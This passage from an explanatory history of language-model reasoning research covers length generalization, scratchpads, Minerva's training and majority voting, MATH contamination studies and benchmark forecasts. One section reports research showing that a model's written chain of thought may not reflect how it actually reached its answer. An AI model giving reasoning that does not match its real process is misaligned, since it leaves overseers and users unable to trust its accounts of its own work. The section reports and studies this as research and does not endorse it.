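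The researchers fine-tuned versions of LaMDA with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters on strings of 10 to 21 digits and on programs of 3 to 8 lines. Accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect at those lengths but fell quickly on longer problems, where the largest model did hardly better than the smallest. As a check, the researchers trained other models on programs with the lines in random order, which makes it impossible to follow the program step by step. On longer programs, these models did about as well as those trained on the intact versions.

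The models had evidently found shortcuts that work only at familiar lengths. In another parity test, every string had 30 digits and only the number of ones varied. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones scored 100% within that range and no better than chance outside it. Anil and colleagues concluded that the models were counting all the ones at once and had learned which totals were odd, which doesn't work for totals they hadn't seen. Models that performed equally well at the training lengths could also perform very differently beyond them, depending on settings such as the learning rate.

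Fine-tuning with a scratchpad did not solve the problem of generalizing to longer inputs, although Nye and colleagues had seen some improvement on longer sums. When the input was too long, the models made mistakes even in early scratchpad steps that they could do correctly for shorter inputs. Anil and colleagues then hid every token irrelevant to the current step, and the models generalized perfectly, showing that they had learned to carry out a step but not to find the right place in a longer text.

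Few-shot prompting with a scratchpad worked much better on parity. The researchers rephrased the task as a story in which a coin starts heads up and named people in turn flip it or leave it alone. Given a few short examples in the prompt, a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters could follow the coin through as many as 20 steps with good accuracy, without fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned this model to write the steps without examples in the prompt, its accuracy improved overall but fell on the longest problems. Fine-tuning it with examples in the prompt improved accuracy at all lengths.

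Anil and colleagues inferred that a model may learn some skills better from a prompt than from unlimited training data. Their evidence seems to support a narrower claim, that a prompt helps a model extend a procedure it can already partly follow. On variable assignment, where LaMDA did poorly from the start, adding examples to the prompts during fine-tuning made little difference. Even on parity, the advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the coin story with an artificial format.

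Even a model that follows the right procedure makes occasional mistakes. In the coin task, the fine-tuned model's error rate per step was roughly constant, so its chance of getting the whole solution right fell with each added step. The same happens with long answers under exact-match scoring.

Since then, *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) has proved that training can produce this ability, and *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) has reported that access to tools makes it possible in state space models, an alternative to the Transformer. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits without tools and write just the answer. Accuracy still fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made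 errors at 20 digits. Other prompts did not help significantly. A version of Gemini that could run code did far better, and failed mainly when it did not use the code or copied the result wrongly.

In most errors, the model either misaligned the two numbers or misjudged the carry in a column that added up to 9 or 10, on either side of the cutoff for carrying. These two kinds accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In several models, the carry errors seemed to occur independently, so the chance of a correct answer fell with each additional column near the cutoff, much as it did with each coin flip.

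### Two forms of intelligence

Gur-Ari described the same weakness to Modern CTO in 2025. He said that a model his team had trained at Google could pass university entrance exams in mathematics. Given a few examples, it could also add eight-digit numbers with "80 something percent" accuracy without writing any steps, but its performance dropped sharply with more digits. He did not name the model, but the description fits Minerva, which Google had trained further on mathematical and scientific text. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) reports that Minerva correctly did more than 80% of ten-digit additions and more than 20% of 18-digit ones.

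A child who has learned long addition can add numbers of any length. Some people conclude from this contrast that the model is not truly intelligent, but Gur-Ari sees a different form of intelligence, neither better nor worse. He argues that the difference comes from the conditions in which each developed, though he calls the idea highly speculative. Animals evolved with few resources and few chances to learn, so they had to learn quickly from a handful of examples. Developers give models enormous amounts of data and computation, and nothing in training pushes a model to compress what it has learned into a compact algorithm such as long addition, so we should not expect it to generalize as people do.

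His comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the child has pencil and paper. Gur-Ari says he could not add eight-digit numbers in his head as well as the model did. Scratchpads make the comparison more even, and with them models handled somewhat longer sums and much longer coin problems. But in those experiments the models followed an algorithm that people had supplied in the training data or the prompt.

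When Anil and colleagues let models find their own method, the models learned a shortcut, as Gur-Ari would predict. Training rewarded accuracy at the lengths in the data, and the shortcut was accurate enough at those lengths. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found a similar shortcut in addition. The models it studied look only one column ahead to decide whether a digit needs a carry. In 256 + 147, the tens column adds up to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on a carry from the units, two columns away, and the models have to guess.

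Other evidence shows that training can produce compact methods. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a small network that first memorised a table of examples and, with further training, replaced them with a simple circuit that does the calculation. It also describes a general circuit in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that adds ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. This evidence contradicts the strongest version of Gur-Ari's claim, that there is no reason at all to expect a general method, but it does not show that models have learned long addition. According to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), most studies of such circuits leave out problems with carries, and no earlier work had established that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm.

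Gur-Ari's premise is also about training methods, which developers can change. In 2021, he and his co-authors proposed rewarding models for shorter scratchpads, which would create the kind of pressure towards efficiency that he finds missing.

These experiments show that a model's errors differ from a person's, so a high score on short problems is a poor guide to performance on long ones. They cannot settle whether to call what the models do intelligence. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agrees that AI does not reason like humans and argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

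### Do the written steps show how a model reached its answer?

Wei and colleagues hoped that a chain of thought would help explain a model's behaviour, though they noted that they could not fully account for the underlying computation. They read 50 chains in which LaMDA had reached the correct answer and found the reasoning sound in 48. However, a model may not have used the reasoning it wrote out, even if that reasoning is sound. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its steps correspond to the process that the model actually used.

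They cannot observe that process directly, so they look for inconsistencies. For example, they might ask a model whether one river is longer than another, then swap the rivers and ask again. If it answers yes both times and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument cannot be the real reason. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found that models trained to think at length are generally more faithful than others but "still not entirely faithful". *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews tests in which researchers shorten a chain, reword it or insert a mistake to see whether the answer changes. The results depend on the model, the task and the structure of the chain.

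The scratchpad experiments suggest one reason for this variation. A model that cannot add two long numbers directly has to use the carries it wrote down, so the text is part of the calculation. But when a model can answer a question without writing any steps, the explanation it writes may not affect the answer.

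## Minerva applies scale to mathematics, 2022 to 2026

### Training PaLM on formulas

In June 2022 Google introduced Minerva, a language model that solves mathematics and science problems by writing out its steps. Lewkowycz and colleagues, who came from several Google teams, took an existing language model, trained it further on mathematical text, and had it attempt each question many times. They used none of the changes that many researchers at the time thought such problems would need. *Minerva*, an announcement that Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) signed as members of the Blueshift team, lists these as major advances in network design and training, access to tools such as a program that runs Python code, or a more profound change of approach.

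The researchers built Minerva by further training PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They collected 38.5 billion tokens, a little over half from research papers on the arXiv preprint server and the rest from web pages containing formulas. General text from PaLM's original training data made up 5% of the final mix. The training task was still to predict the next token.

Lewkowycz and colleagues call this dataset the main novelty of their work. Programs that clean web pages for training usually strip out symbols and formatting, and much of a formula's meaning is in its formatting. For example, E = mc² without its superscript becomes E = mc2. To avoid this, the researchers looked for pages that use MathJax, a tool for displaying formulas in a browser, and removed most of the pages' code but kept the mathematical notation. The model was therefore trained on whole formulas next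 to the sentences that explain them.

The smallest of the three versions processed 164 billion tokens in this training, or about four passes through the mathematical data. The middle one processed 109 billion, nearly three passes. The largest processed only 26 billion, less than one pass, and the researchers call it "highly undertrained" compared with the other two.

### Majority voting

The hardest of the established tests was MATH, a set of about 12,000 school competition problems published in 2021. Before each problem, the researchers showed Minerva the same four solved examples. The model then wrote a step-by-step solution of up to 512 tokens, ending in a final answer. A program compared only that answer with the correct one, and counted equivalent forms such as 1/√3 and √3/3 as equal.

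A language model can produce different solutions to the same problem if it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, instead of always writing the most likely next token. In majority voting, which other researchers had recently introduced, the model writes many solutions this way and a program selects the most common final answer.

Suppose the right answer appears in 35 of 100 solutions and no wrong answer appears in more than 10. A solution picked at random has a 35% chance of being right, but the vote gives the right answer because the 65 wrong solutions are split among many answers. Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 20 solutions give the same wrong answer and only 15 are right, the vote gives the wrong answer, and drawing more solutions will probably not change that.

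For this reason, the benefit of sampling more solutions levels off. On MATH, voting over 64 solutions per problem gave 97% of the accuracy the researchers reached with many more. The share of problems with at least one correct solution keeps rising for longer. With 256 solutions per problem, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva produced the right final answer at least once on 84.5% of MATH problems, but voting selected it on only 43.4%. Picking the solution to which the model gave the highest probability worked significantly worse than voting.

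### Scores by model size

Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested Minerva on the GSM8K word problems and on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. For a fourth test, they collected 272 undergraduate problems from MIT courses on subjects such as differential equations, solid-state chemistry and special relativity.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU science | Undergraduate |
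|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion | 1.5% | 4.1% | 22.0% | 1.5% |
| Minerva, 8 billion | 14.1% | 16.2% | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| The same, with voting | 25.4% | 28.4% | 43.4% | 12.5% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 4.4% | 33.0% | 39.1% | 5.9% |
| Minerva, 62 billion | 27.6% | 52.4% | 53.9% | 12.9% |
| The same, with voting | 43.4% | 68.5% | 63.5% | 23.5% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 8.8% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 7.1% |
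| Minerva, 540 billion | 33.6% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 17.6% |
| The same, with voting | 50.3% | 78.5% | 75.0% | 30.8% |
| Previous published best | 6.9% | 74.4% | 54.9% | – |

On MATH, the right data mattered more than size. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which has more than 60 times as many parameters. For the largest model, the further training added about 25 percentage points and voting another 17. On GSM8K, the further training added only about 2 points to the largest model, perhaps because school word problems contain few formulas. Nearly all the improvement came from voting. PaLM had set the previous record of 74.4%, also with voting.

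Minerva's lead on MATH was smaller than it appears from the rise from 6.9% to 50.3%. The 6.9% came from GPT-2, a much older and smaller model than GPT-3. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public language model, and it scored 19.1% with one solution per problem, compared with 33.6% for Minerva.

The researchers also gave Minerva Poland's national mathematics exam for school leavers. The 62-billion-parameter version scored 57%, which was the national average in 2021, and the largest version scored 65%. When they fine-tuned PaLM and Minerva on MATH's training problems, only PaLM improved significantly, which suggests that Minerva's training on broad mathematical text had already covered most of what it could learn from those problems.

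To see what difference size makes, the team compared the two smaller versions on 216 problems where exactly one of them was right and both votes were fairly clear. The 62-billion-parameter version was right on 201 of them. On those problems, the 8-billion-parameter version's errors were mostly faulty reasoning (82) and faulty calculation (70). It skipped the steps and answered immediately in only four cases.

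### Faulty steps and memorised answers

Because the program checked only final answers, a solution could count as correct even if its reasoning was wrong. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 MATH problems, 20 from each of the five difficulty levels, and estimated that 8% of the correct answers rested on incomplete or incorrect reasoning. At the hardest level the figure was 30%, though it comes from at most 20 solutions. Correct answers with faulty reasoning were more common when they gave credit for any right answer among 256 attempts. Allowing for these reduced the 84.5% mentioned above to at least 68%, by their estimate.

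The test problems might also have been in Minerva's training data, and the researchers looked for signs of this in three ways. First, they took the 100 problems that the model had solved with the clearest majorities and searched the mathematical web pages for similar text. They read the 250 closest matches and found none of the problems. Second, they changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved. It was not clearly more accurate on the originals. Third, they discarded every solution that closely resembled the official one and counted the votes again, which hardly changed the score.

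These checks make it unlikely that memorised solutions explain most of Minerva's result, but they are small. Some MATH problems were available online, and the search covered only the new web pages, not the text on which Google originally trained PaLM.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, measured how much such a leak can help. They trained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores hardly changed with up to about ten copies, but they rose sharply at around 100, and at 316 the models could reach near-perfect scores. The loss on the test solutions was much more sensitive. With a single copy, most models reached a lower loss than the researchers estimate unlimited training on clean text would give.

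Long memorised solutions were much harder to reproduce than short ones, because one wrong token can throw the model off the text it has learned. A higher temperature, which makes sampling more random, also disrupted recall. At 1,000 copies, raising it from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40. But scores stayed stable up to a temperature of about 0.56, and Minerva's voting used 0.6, so its sampling would probably have given little protection against recall. The results for a few copies are reassuring about Minerva, but larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and even the smallest Minerva is about 25 times larger than any model in this experiment.

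Schaeffer and colleagues also found an error in a widely used program for scoring MATH answers. The program marked about 30% of the benchmark's own reference solutions as wrong. They warned that MATH scores published over the previous year or more may be incorrect. Minerva's scores are older and come from a different program.

Lewkowycz and colleagues list three limits of their approach. They had no automatic way to check whether a solution was correct. The model could not use a calculator or run code, so complicated arithmetic remained difficult. And because it learned from a large amount of text, they had little direct control over which abilities it acquired.

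### The forecast for MATH

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created MATH, opened a forecasting contest with prize money. Forecasters, most of them professionals, predicted the best score AI systems would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. For MATH, where the best score was then 6.9%, they predicted 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025. Google released Minerva's score of 50.3% on June 30, 2022, the day the first forecast came due. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the score had reached the level expected for 2025 three years early.

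The forecasters had also given ranges, and 50.3% was far outside what they considered likely. The contest's website limited how wide some ranges could be, but this does not explain the miss. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that even if wider ranges had been allowed, he would very likely have put less than a 5% chance on a score that high. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a separate prediction without such limits. The group gave about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

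Machine learning researchers would probably have made worse forecasts. Steinhardt had been surprised that the contest's forecasts were so high, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do.

Progress was also faster than the forecasters expected on MMLU and somewhat faster on a video benchmark, but slower on recognising images altered to fool a network. The forecasters had little evidence to work with on MATH. One reader of Steinhardt's review recalled that the only published scores came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without step-by-step reasoning or voting. By mid-2022 davinci-002 could already beat the 12.7% forecast with no special mathematical training, so the forecasters were surprised partly because they had extrapolated from weak early attempts.

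### Are general methods enough?

Gur-Ari told AI Native Dev that Minerva was his team's "eureka moment". Many people in the field had believed that mathematics and code needed special treatment. Some worked on symbolic methods, which represent a problem as formal expressions and transform them by fixed rules. Others tried neurosymbolic methods, which combine such rules with a neural network. Gur-Ari says reasoning had seemed further out of reach to him too. He was surprised by how far a model could get with the same design and training method that produce poetry or legal text, given enough data and computation. He concluded that reasoning is not a special case, though he still considers much of the symbolic work relevant.

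Minerva's results support much of this claim. A model with no built-in rules of algebra solved half of a set of competition problems that many experts had thought far beyond it. But size was only part of the reason. Google's engineers had to preserve the formulas in the training data, other researchers had found that writing out steps helps, and voting supplied a third of the final MATH score. With voting, the largest model scored only about 7 points more than one with a ninth of its parameters. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* concluded that further gains from size alone would be relatively expensive, although the largest model's short training may have limited its score.

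Later systems added a source of feedback that Minerva lacked. In a 2025 Cognitive Revolution interview, *Code Context is King*, Gur-Ari said that developers had more or less exhausted the text on the internet. He argued that a model can exceed human ability only if it has a reward that does not depend on human judgment. He expected this to happen first with code, because a computer can test a program by running it, and he noted that DeepSeek had already used such feedback in reinforcement learning. He said that experiments could provide the reward in science, but he could not think of a source for essays or poems.

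Reinforcement learning fits his view fairly well, since developers can apply the same algorithm to any task with answers they can check. Formal proof is a stronger challenge to it, because it brings back a symbolic component. In a formal language such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a proof as code, and a program checks every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, and was part of the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof checker removes the first limitation listed in the Minerva paper, that nobody could automatically verify the model's solutions. But someone has to translate the problem into the formal language, and Dyer and Gur-Ari pointed out in 2022 that many problems are not suited to this.

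The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of Gur-Ari's conclusion. Models can learn to reason without a special symbolic design, but making their reasoning reliable has required feedback from outside the text, and in formal mathematics that feedback comes from symbolic software. Lewkowycz and colleagues anticipated this in 2022, writing that a good problem solver should combine language models, code and formal methods.

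### Gur-Ari at Augment

Gur-Ari reasoned that if general methods worked for mathematics, they would probably work for code too. Augment, which he co-founded in 2022, designed its assistants for large organisations, whose programs often run to millions of lines. It started with models that other developers had published, rather than training its own from scratch, and trained them further, partly by reinforcement learning on how users of its free version edited their code.

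His work there also showed him a limit of training on more text. Augment tried fine-tuning models on a customer's code and found that they quickly picked up common patterns, such as the format of comments, but did not learn to call the customer's functions correctly. Searching the code for relevant passages and putting them in the prompt worked better. Gur-Ari says one reason is that models need a great deal of data to learn something, and one company's code is not enough.

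Gur-Ari is optimistic about software work as a whole. He told Modern CTO that there is no fixed amount of software for the world to write, and that past gains in productivity led developers to build more and better software. He also expects models to keep making mistakes that only someone who understands the whole system can fix. He is less sure about individual careers. By the time of the Cognitive Revolution interview, he had not written any code himself in several months. He was advising his 14-year-old to choose work tied to the physical world, such as robotics, because he could not predict what software development would look like in a few years. He has said little about misuse. When Modern CTO's host worried about people directing AI towards aggressive goals, Gur-Ari agreed that a bad actor could do this and called it a risk.

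In October 2026 the software company Harness bought Augment's main products, and Augment's team agreed to join Harness, according to Dotson's *Harness acquires Augment Code to bridge software engineering from idea to deployment* (2026).

### Blueshift and research mathematics

Blueshift continued at Google DeepMind under Adam Brown. Patel, who had earlier described the team's field as mathematics and reasoning, called it science and reasoning when he interviewed Brown again in 2026. The two discussed how close AI is to rediscovering general relativity from scratch, an example that tests how far a system can get without new experiments. Brown explains that Einstein's main clue was a coincidence Newton had already noticed, that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass on which gravity pulls. A system that learns only from experimental feedback, the kind of reward Gur-Ari proposed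 for science, might have no reason to examine that coincidence.

Competition problems no longer separate the best models. In *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that essentially every leading model had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. In May 2026, a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* declared the classic reasoning benchmarks dead. It advised designers of new benchmarks to give up at least one of four properties, all of which MATH had in 2021: the problems use only text, take little time, are easy to grade, and are ones on which human experts still beat models. Epoch AI now also tests models on research problems that no mathematician has solved.

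By the middle of 2026, AI systems were proving dozens of new theorems, and forecasters were again too cautious. A writer at Planned Obsolescence had predicted in January that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. About six months later she decided the prediction had clearly failed, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous (*Hurtling through 2026*).
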